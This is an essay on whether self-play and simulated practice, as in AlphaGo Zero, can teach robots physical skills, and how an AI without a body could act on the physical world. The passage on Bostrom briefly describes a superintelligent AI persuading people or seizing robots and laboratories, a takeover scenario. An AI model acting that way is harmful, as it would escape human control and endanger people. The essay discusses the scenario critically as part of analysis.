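The contrast between board games and physical skills is much older than AlphaGo Zero. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old (quoted in a summary of *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). People now call this Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how complicated these skills are, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. François Chollet, then a deep-learning researcher at Google, similarly warned in Quanta Magazine against overestimating victories at games, because humans aren't very good at games.

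Humanoid robots seem to fit the pattern. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reports that many can perform acrobatics but still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. For *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (March 2026), Quanta Magazine asked researchers behind two leading humanoids whether their robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Hurst answered "not reliably" for Agility's Digit, and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was "totally solved" for Boston Dynamics' Atlas.

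But a backflip is a physical skill too, and a hard one for people, so the difference between thinking and moving can't by itself explain which skills are hard for robots. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, objects that nobody has checked the paradox against the evidence. In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Narayanan suggests that how hard a skill is for AI can depend a lot on whether the domain is closed or open. This explains the robots better, because a backflip on a flat floor is nearly the same movement every time, while stairs and doors vary from building to building.

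If Narayanan is right, Moravec's paradox adds little to the argument against self-play. It is a reason not to assume that a program able to beat people at Go can easily do tasks that people find easier. But it gives no reason to think robots can't learn housework, beyond those on Kurenkov's list.

### Practising on a substitute

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the company Physical Intelligence, made a recent version of the argument in his 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI". Because real robot data is scarce, researchers also train robots on simulations, videos of people, and recordings of people using hand-held grippers. Levine argues that these substitutes can supplement real data but not replace it. He says they help only where they match reality and the model can't distinguish them from it. As models improve, they get better at distinguishing the two, so less of what they learn from the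 substitutes carries over. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but Levine compares this to a lobotomy because the model loses information it could have used.

One reader took up Levine's comparison with tennis and suggested that robots might need only a limited amount of real data, since players can build most of their skill through drills before moving on to strong opponents. Levine replied that quite a few people had called the essay obvious, about half of them meaning obviously right and the other half obviously wrong. Another reader pointed out that each substitute for real data preserves different features of reality. A simulator may get a robot's movements right but miss unusual cases of friction, while a video shows what a person is trying to do but not how a robot's body could do it. Both objections turn Levine's claim into a question of how much real data a given skill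 needs and which substitute reduces that amount most.

Levine plans to make robots useful enough to put to work, then let them improve from what they encounter on the job. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the important date is when this cycle begins. On the podcast Automated, he said that robots learn best from tasks just beyond their current ability. In self-play, an equally strong opponent automatically provides that level of difficulty, but a company deploying robots has to choose suitable jobs for them.

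Eric Jang (2021), who later rebuilt AlphaGo Zero, recalled that he once preferred real-world data for a more practical reason. Anyone can vary what a real robot sees by picking up the nearest household object, while a simulated object has to be programmed. Simulated practice may therefore take little computing but still require a lot of human work.

The other version of the argument concerns research methods. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* that researchers often confuse two uses of a simulator. A simulator can be the task itself, as in Go, or it can stand in for a place where the program will have to learn on the job, such as a water treatment plant. In a simulator, a program can run many copies of its world at once, return to any earlier state, and repeat an action to see the range of outcomes,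 but it can do none of this when running a real plant. Vandergrift and colleagues therefore list AlphaZero among the methods for solving a simulator, not among those suited to learning on the job.

Their experiments show how much these privileges can matter. They reduced the number of simulated copies available to PQN, a learning algorithm known for its speed, from 128 to one. On a small arcade-style game it became much slower, and with the same number of updates it also performed worse until they adjusted its settings. In another test they let a program restart from random states for its first two million steps. It learned a better policy than a version without restarts, and kept the advantage after the restarts stopped.

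The two uses also call for different measures of success. When the simulator is the task, only the best policy at the end matters. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and its losses harmed nobody. A robot that learns in someone's home must also be judged by what it breaks while learning.

Vandergrift and colleagues don't extend this criticism to robots that train in a realistic simulator and then move to the real world. They treat this as a separate case, in which everyone already knows what the simulator is for. Their argument applies mainly after the move, if the robot has to keep learning in a single real kitchen.

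### The case for simulation and self-play

Supporters of self-play can accept most of these differences and still expect it to matter outside games. Ilya Sutskever's talk abstract in *Meta Learning and Self Play* says self-play provides a finely graded curriculum, a potentially endless incentive to improve, and "a way of converting compute into data". An equally strong opponent is always the right level of challenge, and learning to beat it produces a stronger opponent. Each game also creates new training data that no person had to supply. *An observation on self-play*, a forum post from May 2025, argues that this could in principle remove the shortage of training data, because the competing programs increasingly become each other's environment.

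Self-play works best when a task's difficulty comes from the opponent. If two simulated robots compete to rack the same glass, each may learn to anticipate the other, but both learn only the simulator's version of friction. More games would give them more data about the simulator and none about real wet glass. Sutskever also recognized the problem of scoring. He noted that the learner receives rewards in the standard theory but has to work them out from its observations in the real world (Hart, 2018, *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*).

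Simulated practice is useful even without an opponent, and it answers most of the objection that practice would take too long. If 1,000 simulated kitchens each ran at 100 times real speed, 47 years of practice would take about four hours, and the search could return to the same scene as often as needed. Finn and Bengio's objection that the simulated kitchen isn't accurate enough would remain.

Some robotics researchers think that variety in simulations can make up for their limited accuracy. Companies already use simulation to teach humanoids to walk. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a project on handling objects at the Allen Institute for AI, told Understanding AI that his team had bet on "large amounts of diversity in simulation" to overcome the gap between simulation and reality. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, similarly expects that a model that can adapt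 to enough simulated settings and robot bodies will adapt to real ones. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic. Krishna's team tested only rigid and jointed objects, and described cloth, food and tight-fitting parts as open challenges.

Real practice can also run in parallel. A million household robots could complete 4.9 million five-minute runs in about 25 minutes. But Pathak points to a chicken-and-egg problem, since robots need to be useful before they can gather data at work, and they probably need a lot of data to become useful.

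In 2017 and 2018, the two sides disagreed less than the more dramatic headlines suggested. David Silver acknowledged in Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* (2017) that an AI would need to learn from less data and work out the rules to apply the approach to real-world tasks more generally. Demis Hassabis was "pretty sure" that AlphaGo Zero could learn the rules for itself, but expected training to take much longer. Kurenkov, despite his criticism, thought the underlying techniques would probably apply far beyond Go because they are more general than hand-written rules.

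### Which premises experiments can test

Two of the argument's premises need no experiment. A robot can't restore a broken glass to try another sequence of moves, and a kitchen has no built-in rule for who has won. The argument's strength depends on several other premises, which are empirical.

The most important question is how accurate a simulator has to be. Finn's observation about touch is correct, but it doesn't establish how large an error a policy can tolerate. Researchers can measure this by testing simulator-trained policies on real bottle caps, towels and wet glasses. They can also test whether looking ahead in an imperfect model still leads to better actions than not looking ahead, which Bengio's distinction between a perfect model and a learned one doesn't settle.

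The amount of practice a robot would need is also unknown. The figure of 47 robot-years is based on the number of runs used for Go, and a robot that started with some competence might need far fewer. Understanding AI notes that trial and error works better when the robot already succeeds some of the time, for example after learning from people. Learning from people first would reduce the real-world practice needed, but it would give up AlphaGo Zero's principle of learning without human examples.

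The skill also might not carry over to a home that the robot has never seen. Irpan describes an experiment in which pairs of programs learned to play laser tag against each other. They played well against their training partners but not against programs from another run of the same experiment, which differed only in its random starting numbers. A household robot could similarly come to depend on the kitchens it trained in. Irpan also mentions self-play results that seem to contradict this one, and thinks that training across a wide range of environments should help in principle. Researchers can test whether it helps enough by putting the robot in kitchens it did not train in.

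## The reply that a mind without a body can still act on the physical world

The objections to self-play concern how a robot learns to move. Some people accept most of these objections and still expect AI to change a great deal in homes, factories and laboratories, because those places already have people and machines to do physical work. They often lack knowledge of what work to do, and a program can supply that without a body.

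### The argument

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Much physical work goes slowly or badly because nobody involved knows what to do, although existing hands and machines could do it.
2. A system with no body can work out some of what they don't know.
3. It can pass the result to people, machines and instruments that already exist, and they can carry it out.
4. So skill at thinking has physical value before robots are any good.

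The conclusion follows, but the amount of value depends on how much work meets the first three conditions together. Racking a wet glass doesn't meet them, because anyone who can hold a glass already knows where it goes. Finding out why the dishwasher leaves a film on every glass is more likely to meet them. A household with soft water might use too much detergent for years, and one sentence of advice would fix the problem.

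History has examples on a larger scale. *Think Twice* (2013), a defense of the idea that superhuman AI could speed up science, points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first known flight came in 1783. Yudkowsky gives another example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Unlike the balloon, though, the air conditioner needed more than the idea, since workshops could hardly have made a sealed compressor without another couple of centuries of metalworking.

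The argument doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero's training method, and it gives no reason to think that self-play will teach a robot to handle a glass.

### How thinking reaches the physical world

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, includes in his definition of powerful AI most of the ways a mind without a body could act on the physical world. The system he describes has no body beyond a computer screen, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It can also give people directions, order materials and direct experiments, and in theory it could design robots for its own use.

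Design may be the most powerful route, because a factory can make a million objects from one good drawing. It can also remove the need for a manual skill. A dishwasher, for example, sprays plates with hot water, so it doesn't have to scrub them the way a person does. A better rack or a differently shaped glass might help a clumsy robot more than another year of training.

A prediction affects only when people act or which of several actions they choose. If a program warns that a pump will fail within a month, the mechanic makes the same repair as he would have without the warning, but before the pump fails and causes a flood.

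A mind that writes control software can do its thinking before the robot has to act. A falling glass leaves no time for deliberation, but a program written in advance can react in milliseconds. Yudkowsky suggests that people could learn to control the arms of an octopus by training a network with Keras, Chollet's own programming library, and considers this the closest analogy to what an advanced AI would do. The program would still face many of the problems of robotics, such as friction and slipping. How well language models operate robots has to be tested by experiment.

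A system that runs a microscope or a pipetting machine also sees the results and can use them to correct its ideas. Laboratory instruments are easier to run than a kitchen because engineers have deliberately made their surroundings regular, with identical tubes in known positions.

People are the most flexible means by which an AI can act on the physical world. They have eyes, hands and common sense, so the instructions can leave a lot out. An AI could advise someone who is already doing a job or, given money and an internet connection, hire someone to do it. But people can refuse, misunderstand, or find that the law forbids what the AI suggests.

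### From Turing to Forethought

Alan Turing considered machines with and without bodies in his 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing thought replacing every part of a person with machinery, including cameras, microphones and wheels, was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine. Turing rejected this approach as too slow and impractical, and proposed starting with a brain more or less without a body. He suggested games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics as subjects for it.

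Turing (1950) returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He noted that a machine without legs couldn't go out and fill the coal scuttle, but he saw no need to worry much about legs or eyes. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Turing added that the orders a machine without limbs can obey are bound to be "of a rather intellectual character", such as doing homework. This supports the idea that a mind can develop without much of a body, but it doesn't show that such a mind can act on the physical world.

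In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligent AI with no limbs could persuade people to act for it or take control of robots and automated laboratories, and he considered this a danger to humanity. One criticism is that the argument conflates two abilities. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) separates intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things such as technological artifacts. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before steam engines, so most of the difference in what they can do must come from techne. An AI with access to modern tools would start with a lot of techne, but it would depend on the people who own those tools.

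In the 2017 post on AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky anticipated that people who doubted AI could advance quickly outside Go could argue that the real world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. Yudkowsky suggested writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it. A reader of the post argued for taking it seriously because most of what anyone knows comes from other people, and a general AI would also have to rely on human testimony, whereas in Go everything is on the board. That is true, but written testimony is also the easiest kind of information for a system without a body to get.

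Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" treats the question as an economic one. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Amodei compares adding intelligence to hiring more pilots for an air force, which doesn't help much once the planes run out. He argues that one should therefore ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. Marginal Revolution emphasizes human imperfections and existing institutions and laws as constraints. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, on the forum LessWrong, readers discussed whether Amodei had wrongly assumed that AI would stop at the level of the best humans. One pointed to a footnote in which Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter but "non-intelligence factors" eventually to limit its effect.

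In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research organization Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account of people doing physical work for an AI. They expect physical production to speed up in three stages: people working under AI direction, then robot factories that build more robot factories, and finally machines that build things on an atomic scale. People come first because directing them takes only cognitive advances, while even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to manufacture by the millions.

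In their description, workers wear sensors, perhaps just phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI gives each of them specific advice in real time. The AI also uses the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and adjusts the plans for large projects as it follows everyone's work.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate very roughly that all this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organizations and 2 for people who move into manual work after AI takes over office jobs, which gives exactly 12. The last factor comes from additional workers, so knowing better what to do accounts for about a sixfold gain.

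The factor for workers rests partly on studies of mostly manual jobs, in which the very best workers produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Using the studies this way assumes that advice could close that gap, although some of the gap must come from strength, practice or motivation. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar allowance for firms, since good advice doesn't quickly replace old equipment. They also warn that raising productivity this way might reduce people's freedom, and they expect the gains to run out because humans can only work so efficiently. After that, increasing output further requires robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill keep AI-directed human labor as the first phase.

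### Chollet and Yudkowsky on surroundings

François Chollet argued against the idea of an all-powerful isolated mind in a 2017 essay, which Yudkowsky answered almost paragraph by paragraph in the MIRI reply. Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, surroundings and culture, so nobody can make a "brain in jar" arbitrarily intelligent by improving the brain alone. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. He also argued that if an exceptional brain were enough, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional control over their circumstances, but they mostly don't.

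Yudkowsky replied that no major writer on the subject thinks problem-solving can happen without an environment. Human brains work in a wide range of environments, including the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for. Chollet was right that a mind needs some experience to master a new body, but this doesn't show that it needs a lot. Yudkowsky asked why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body.

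Yudkowsky also rejected the evidence from IQ because humans all have nearly the same kind of brain, so comparing them shows little about what a very different mind could do. No person could work out Go strategy alone and then beat the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days.

That example is good evidence against treating human limits as limits for machines, but poor evidence about how long learning takes in the physical world, because AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules and could play millions of games in those three days. Yudkowsky speculated that a "MotorCortex Zero" might spend three days in self-play with randomly generated bodies and then quickly learn to control any similar one. His suggestion that self-play carries over to robots goes well beyond the claim that a mind can act through existing hands, and he offered it only as a "maybe".

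Chollet's main point weakens the argument that a mind can act without a body less than it first seems to. A program that can read scientific papers, write to suppliers and send designs to a factory has many of the surroundings that Chollet considers necessary, including the tools and institutions where Chollet locates most human intelligence. Chollet's view does make it less likely that one system could get far ahead of everyone else by itself.

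James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas have since taken a similar position in the journal *Science*. According to Meyer, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that transformative intelligence has never come from a single godlike mind and that the next intelligence explosion may already have begun unnoticed. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme (2026) admires Evans but sees the idea of an imminent collective superintelligence of AI agents as one of the AI industry's narratives.

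Yudkowsky doubts that groups think so well together. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. The result suggests that people pool their thinking inefficiently. But chess has no physical work to divide up, as building a bridge does, and thousands of people would certainly beat Kasparov at that.

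### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a smart enough AI could solve problems just by thinking. *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, quotes a scenario in which a new AI works out protein folding within hours and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build more advanced ones.

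Kelly replies that reading and thinking alone won't reveal how a cell ages. That takes experiments, which on living things last days, months or years, however fast the AI thinks. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but people still have to check them against real cells, and they can't do that faster than the cells grow.

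Kelly objects to the idea that a few hours of thought could replace years of data, not to the emails or the laboratories. Kelly writes that useful AIs "have to be embodied in the world" because they need experiments, prototypes and failures. An AI that directed a laboratory would have all of these, even without a robot body.

*Think Twice* responds directly to Kelly. It accepts that experiments are necessary and lists four ways to get more out of them: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. A more intelligent mind might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would need a thousand to learn. If each experiment took two weeks and they had to run one after another, a thousand would take 38 years and ten would take 20 weeks, with cells growing at the same rate in both cases. Nobody knows whether ten would be enough,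 and the answer surely differs between problems.

*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within about six years. It estimates, subjectively, that innovation was three to four times faster than in a similar period before the war. The laws of physics hadn't changed, so the earlier pace can't have been the fastest possible. But wartime governments paid for far more researchers and equipment, so the example shows the value of resources at least as much as that of thought.

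Kelly expects, or at least hopes, that AI will speed up discovery significantly. The disagreement is about how many experiments a given discovery needs, and only experience with particular problems can settle that.

### Whether real intelligence needs a body

Some researchers think a program without a body will never be intelligent enough for any of this. In Freethink's *Does AI need a "body" to become truly intelligent?*, Akshara Rai, a research scientist at Meta, says such systems "can never be truly intelligent", because fully understanding the world requires acting on it and observing what happens. On this view, which Freethink calls the embodiment hypothesis, a purely digital AI may do well at narrow tasks but will always reach a limit. Brooks, who has spent a career on embodied intelligence, regards interaction with people as the basis of intelligence.

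Turing's example of Helen Keller only partly answers those who argue that a mind needs a body. Keller couldn't see or hear, but she had hands and a sense of touch, and she learned what a word was while water from a pump ran over one hand. Her education shows that a mind can do without sight and hearing, but not that it can do without a body.

A better answer is that useful work doesn't require "true" intelligence. If a program correctly calculates how much weight a shelf can hold, the shelf stays up, whatever the program understands about heaviness. If the lack of a body leaves gaps in its understanding, they should appear as mistakes in the design, such as a handle that nobody can grip or an assembly step that takes three hands. People can test for these and send the design back. A system that runs instruments also gets some of the experience that Rai asks for, since it acts and then gets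 data on the result. The embodiment hypothesis could still be right that lacking a body limits how intelligent a system can become, but a system can be very useful without reaching that limit.

### Skill that nobody can write down

Much practical skill never gets into books. Boyuan Chen, who heads the General Robotics Lab at Duke University, told Freethink that people can't even write down the rules of their own social norms. A cook can tell by feel when dough is ready, and an AI that has read every cookbook may still lack that skill.

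Turing discussed a general form of this problem, which is that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every situation. If a traffic light shows red and green together, a person may decide that it's safest to stop, but stopping may cause difficulties later. Turing accepted this but denied that it put such conduct beyond machines, because behavior can follow laws of nature without following any rule that someone could state as advice. AlphaGo Zero is a good example, since it learned to judge Go positions without anyone writing down how to do it.

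This helps a machine to learn, but is less help in teaching people. Even if an AI acquired the cook's feel for dough, it might be unable to put that feel into words for a beginner. But it can use skill that people already have. For example, a plumber who learns from an AI which joint is leaking doesn't need to be told how to hold a wrench.

Instructions therefore help most when people have skilled hands but lack some knowledge. They help much less when someone knows what to do but can't yet do it, like a beginner on the violin. An AI watching through a camera could correct the beginner's mistakes as a teacher would, but the beginner would still have to practise.

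### How much faster thinking helps

Suppose a share f of the time a job takes is thinking, and the rest is physical work. If the thinking becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If the job originally took one unit of time, the physical part still takes 1 − f and the thinking now takes f/s. The formula divides the old time by the new. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. As s grows, the speed-up approaches a limit of 1/(1 − f).

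| Share of thinking, f | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.4 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.91 | 10 |

If someone spends 40 minutes working out why a dishwasher won't drain and 60 minutes replacing the pump, f is 0.4. An instant diagnosis would cut the job from 100 minutes to 60, making it 1.67 times as fast. Extra intelligence can't improve on that as long as the pump has to be replaced.

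But a better diagnosis might show that the pump is fine and the filter is clogged, which takes five minutes to clean. The job would then be 20 times as fast. The formula leaves this out because it treats the physical work as fixed. If a better plan cuts the physical work to a fraction r of the original, the speed-up becomes 1 / (r(1 − f) + f/s). Halving the physical work when f is 0.4 doubles the ceiling to 3.33. A wrong diagnosis, even an instant one, wipes out the whole gain if it leads to 100 minutes of work on the wrong part.

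In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky supposes that AI researchers think 1,000 times faster but can't do new physics or biology experiments, and guesses that progress might speed up 50 times. In the simple formula, that requires thinking to take up about 98% of research time. He also guesses that processors 1,000 times faster would speed up research by at most five times, and a fivefold gain would require computing to take up about 80%. These can't both be fixed shares of the same job, because they add up to more than 100%. Yudkowsky avoids the conflict by assuming that the faster researchers would switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner.

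The formula also describes one job at a time. A single system could advise a million people at once, so total output could grow a lot even if no repair took less than five minutes. But the advice might create a new shortage. If everyone learned on the same day that their dishwasher needed a new seal, shops would run out of seals, much as Amodei's air force runs out of planes.

A mind without a body can barely help with loading the dishwasher in any of these ways. Almost none of the work is thinking, and a better plan removes few of the steps. People who are tired of doing it already know how, and they would still need a robot to do it for them.

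## Robots that practise in simulation, with and without an opponent

Robots have no simulator as exact as the rules of Go. Since 2018, engineers have run many experiments to test whether practice in a slightly inaccurate simulator is still useful, and the results depend heavily on the task. Walking skills learned in simulation carry over well to real robots, and table tennis skills now do too, but skills for handling objects still carry over unevenly.

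### Making up for a wrong simulator

*Domain randomization* means training a policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different physics. Before each practice run, the program draws a value for friction, another for the object's mass, another for the motors' delay and so on, from ranges that engineers have chosen. The policy attempts the task under those settings and gets its reward, and then the program draws new settings. Training looks for the policy with the best average over all of them:

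maximize E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is one complete set of physical settings, and J is again the policy's average total reward. Researchers hope the real world's settings fall within the ranges.

Suppose a robot lifts a 300-gram glass between two fingers. The glass weighs about 3 newtons, so each finger must press with at least 3/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is always 0.5 in simulation, 3 newtons is enough, and a policy may learn to press with 3.1. It will then drop a wet glass with a μ of 0.2, which needs 7.5 newtons per finger. If the simulator instead draws μ at random from between 0.2 and 0.6, a policy that presses with 8 newtons never drops the glass.

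But this policy squeezes every glass as if it were wet. If a thin wine glass breaks at 7 newtons, no fixed grip is safe for both that glass and a wet one. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, describe this as the usual drawback of randomization. The policy copes with a wide range of physics but can't fully exploit any particular one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, add that too much randomization can make a policy too cautious to do the task at all. A policy with some memory can avoid part of the problem by starting gently and tightening its grip when the glass begins to slip.

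The number of versions matters too. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), Yarden As, Dhruva Tirumala and colleagues trained one walking policy for a four-legged robot in 128 randomized copies of the simulator, and another in 8,192. The two did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot, the policy trained in 128 copies was less stable and received a much lower reward.

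The other approach is to measure the robot and correct the simulator. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, did this for an arm with seven joints:

1. They made the real joints swing back and forth at changing frequencies, and recorded the positions and velocities.
2. They gave the simulated arm the same commands.
3. They added up the squared differences between the simulated and recorded motion.
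4. A search program adjusted the inertia, friction and control settings of the simulated joints to make that total as small as possible.

This corrects the simulated arm but not the objects it touches, so Marangola and colleagues still randomized the objects' friction and appearance. When equations describe a motor badly, engineers can instead train a small neural network on the recordings and use it to simulate the motor.

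Yamamori and colleagues do the reverse and adjust the robot, giving each real joint a controller that makes it respond like the ideal motor in the simulator. In a reaching task, their arm strayed from the simulated path by an average of 2.6 millimeters, compared with 37 millimeters under the motors' factory controller. A simple hand-tuned controller reduced the error to 4.7 millimeters, so most of the improvement came from dropping the factory settings. The method can't make a motor exceed its physical limits, and it doesn't help with a slippery glass.

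### A robot hand and some walking robots

The best-known early test was OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which a human-like robot hand with 24 joints turned a block in its fingers until the requested faces pointed the right way. The policy controlling the hand practised only in simulation, where friction, masses, sizes, motor strength and delays varied, and it had a memory that let it adjust to the physics it met. On the real hand, it reached a median of 13 orientations in a row before failing, compared with zero for a policy that had practised without this variation. Varying the simulation raised the practice needed from about 3 simulated years to about 100, which thousands of processors completed in 50 hours.

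A year later, the same kind of hand solved a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary algorithm worked out which face to turn next, so the policy only had to learn how to turn it. OpenAI's training program now widened the ranges automatically whenever the policy had mastered the current ones. This kept the task hard enough to learn from, as an improving opponent does in self-play. After about 13,000 simulated years of practice with this single object, the hand still solved the cube in only 20% of attempts from the hardest scrambles, and in 60% from scrambles that needed about half as many turns.

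Walking was much easier. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, using a neural network to model its motors in the simulator. The real robot ran 25% faster than its previous record and learned to get up after a fall. By 2021, Rudin and colleagues had cut the training time to under 4 minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for rough terrain by simulating thousands of robots at once on a single graphics processor. In 2022, Miki and colleagues took an ANYmal on an hour-long hike in the Alps, which it finished in the time recommended for human hikers.

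One reason for the difference is that a walking simulator mostly has to model the robot's own body accurately, and engineers can measure that body in advance. The ground matters too, but the robot only has to push against it, not move it to a particular place. If a foot lands a centimeter off, the next step can correct the error, whereas the same error is enough to make a finger miss the edge of a cube.

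### Ace, a table tennis robot that learned from human shots

Table tennis leaves a robot less room for error than walking. Robots have played it since 1983, mostly in friendly rallies. A DeepMind robot described in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) reached the level of a decent amateur, winning 13 of 29 matches but none against the most advanced players. Ace, a robot from Sony's research company, Sony AI, has gone much further. It appeared on the cover of *Nature* in April 2026 and is the strongest evidence so far that practice in an imperfect simulator can prepare a robot to compete physically with experts.

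*Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that Sony built because no industrial robot on sale was fast enough. Its six-joint arm rides on a stage that slides in two directions, for eight joints in all. The racket reaches 22 meters per second, and the arm can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds. The team wanted the racket's angle accurate to 0.003 radians, about a sixth of a degree, because a larger error could move the ball's landing point by more than 10 centimeters. Forehand and backhand are mirror images for this arm, so Sony could reflect the training data, much as AlphaGo Zero's training reflected the board.

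The robot uses nine cameras to locate the ball 200 times a second and three more, which register only changes in brightness, to measure its spin. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives the total delay between seeing and acting as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite human players. A ball moving at 20 meters per second travels 40 centimeters in the robot's reaction time and 4.6 meters in the person's, which is longer than the table. People therefore have to predict where the ball will go by reading the opponent's movements.

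The ball is often in the air for less than a quarter of a second between shots, so Ace has no time for a search like AlphaGo Zero's. In rallies, its policy acts directly on sensor data. Serves allow more preparation, so Sony's programs search for good ones in simulation beforehand, and engineers try them on the robot and throw out those that fail.

The rally policy practised entirely in simulation. Each practice run began with a ball in flight toward the robot. For the version in Nature, 60% of the balls came from statistical models of recorded human shots (36% from elite players, 18% from coaches and 6% from beginners), and the simulator generated the other 40%. The network that estimated values received exact information about the ball, while the policy received only delayed, imperfect readings like those from real sensors. The robot doesn't need the value network during a real match, so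 that network could rely on information available only in simulation. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, doubted that this would work until he saw the results.

Ace learned to return shots that Sony had recorded or generated, and the shots got harder only when Sony changed them. This isn't self-play in AlphaGo Zero's sense, because no second player learned alongside Ace and looked for its weaknesses. Michael Spranger, Sony AI's president, has said that the robot "plays against itself to improve", but he may have been thinking of the shots that came from the simulator.

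Sony AI (2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, defined as people with more than ten years of intensive training. Ace scored 16 points directly from serves in those matches, and its five opponents together scored eight. It then lost both its matches against professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, winning only one game, according to Gizmodo. In December it beat a professional for the first time.

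The results from early 2026 are much better. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), Ace won at least one match against seven of the eight professionals it played between February and April. It won every match against Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and against Miu Hirano, who had once been 5th. Mukai and colleagues report wins against eight of nine professionals, perhaps because Shiomi played two series and they counted her twice.

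Five of the nine series were internal tests without outside umpires, so wins in those count for less. In the four with umpires, Ace won every match against the two women, but only a third of its matches against one of the men and half against the other. Hirano guessed that it might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The professionals were also playing Ace for the first time, and nobody has yet had months to look for weaknesses like those that specially trained opponents found in KataGo.

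Between the two sets of results, Sony AI added shots from the earlier matches to the training data and revised all three of its physics models of the ball's flight, its bounce off the table and its contact with the racket. Each model combines equations with a correction learned from data. The matches had exposed errors that nobody could have found without strong opponents. For example, the simulator overestimated air resistance at high speed, so opponents' smashes stayed in the air longer than it predicted. Sony also enlarged the networks, fitted stronger motors and made the cameras' ball detection slightly faster, so the match data doesn't account for all of Ace's improvement.

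As Ace improved, it could play stronger people, whose faster shots gave Sony the data to improve the simulator. Self-play automatically provides stronger opponents as the player improves, but Sony needed a year, a custom-built robot and a series of professionals willing to play Ace.

### Robots that trained against copies of themselves

A few projects have used self-play for physical games. The best known is DeepMind's, which trained humanoid robots about half a meter tall to play one-on-one football (Haarnoja et al., *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In simulation, one policy learned to get up from the floor and another learned to score against an untrained opponent. A third learned from both, then played against earlier copies of itself. This third policy then ran on the real robots without further training.

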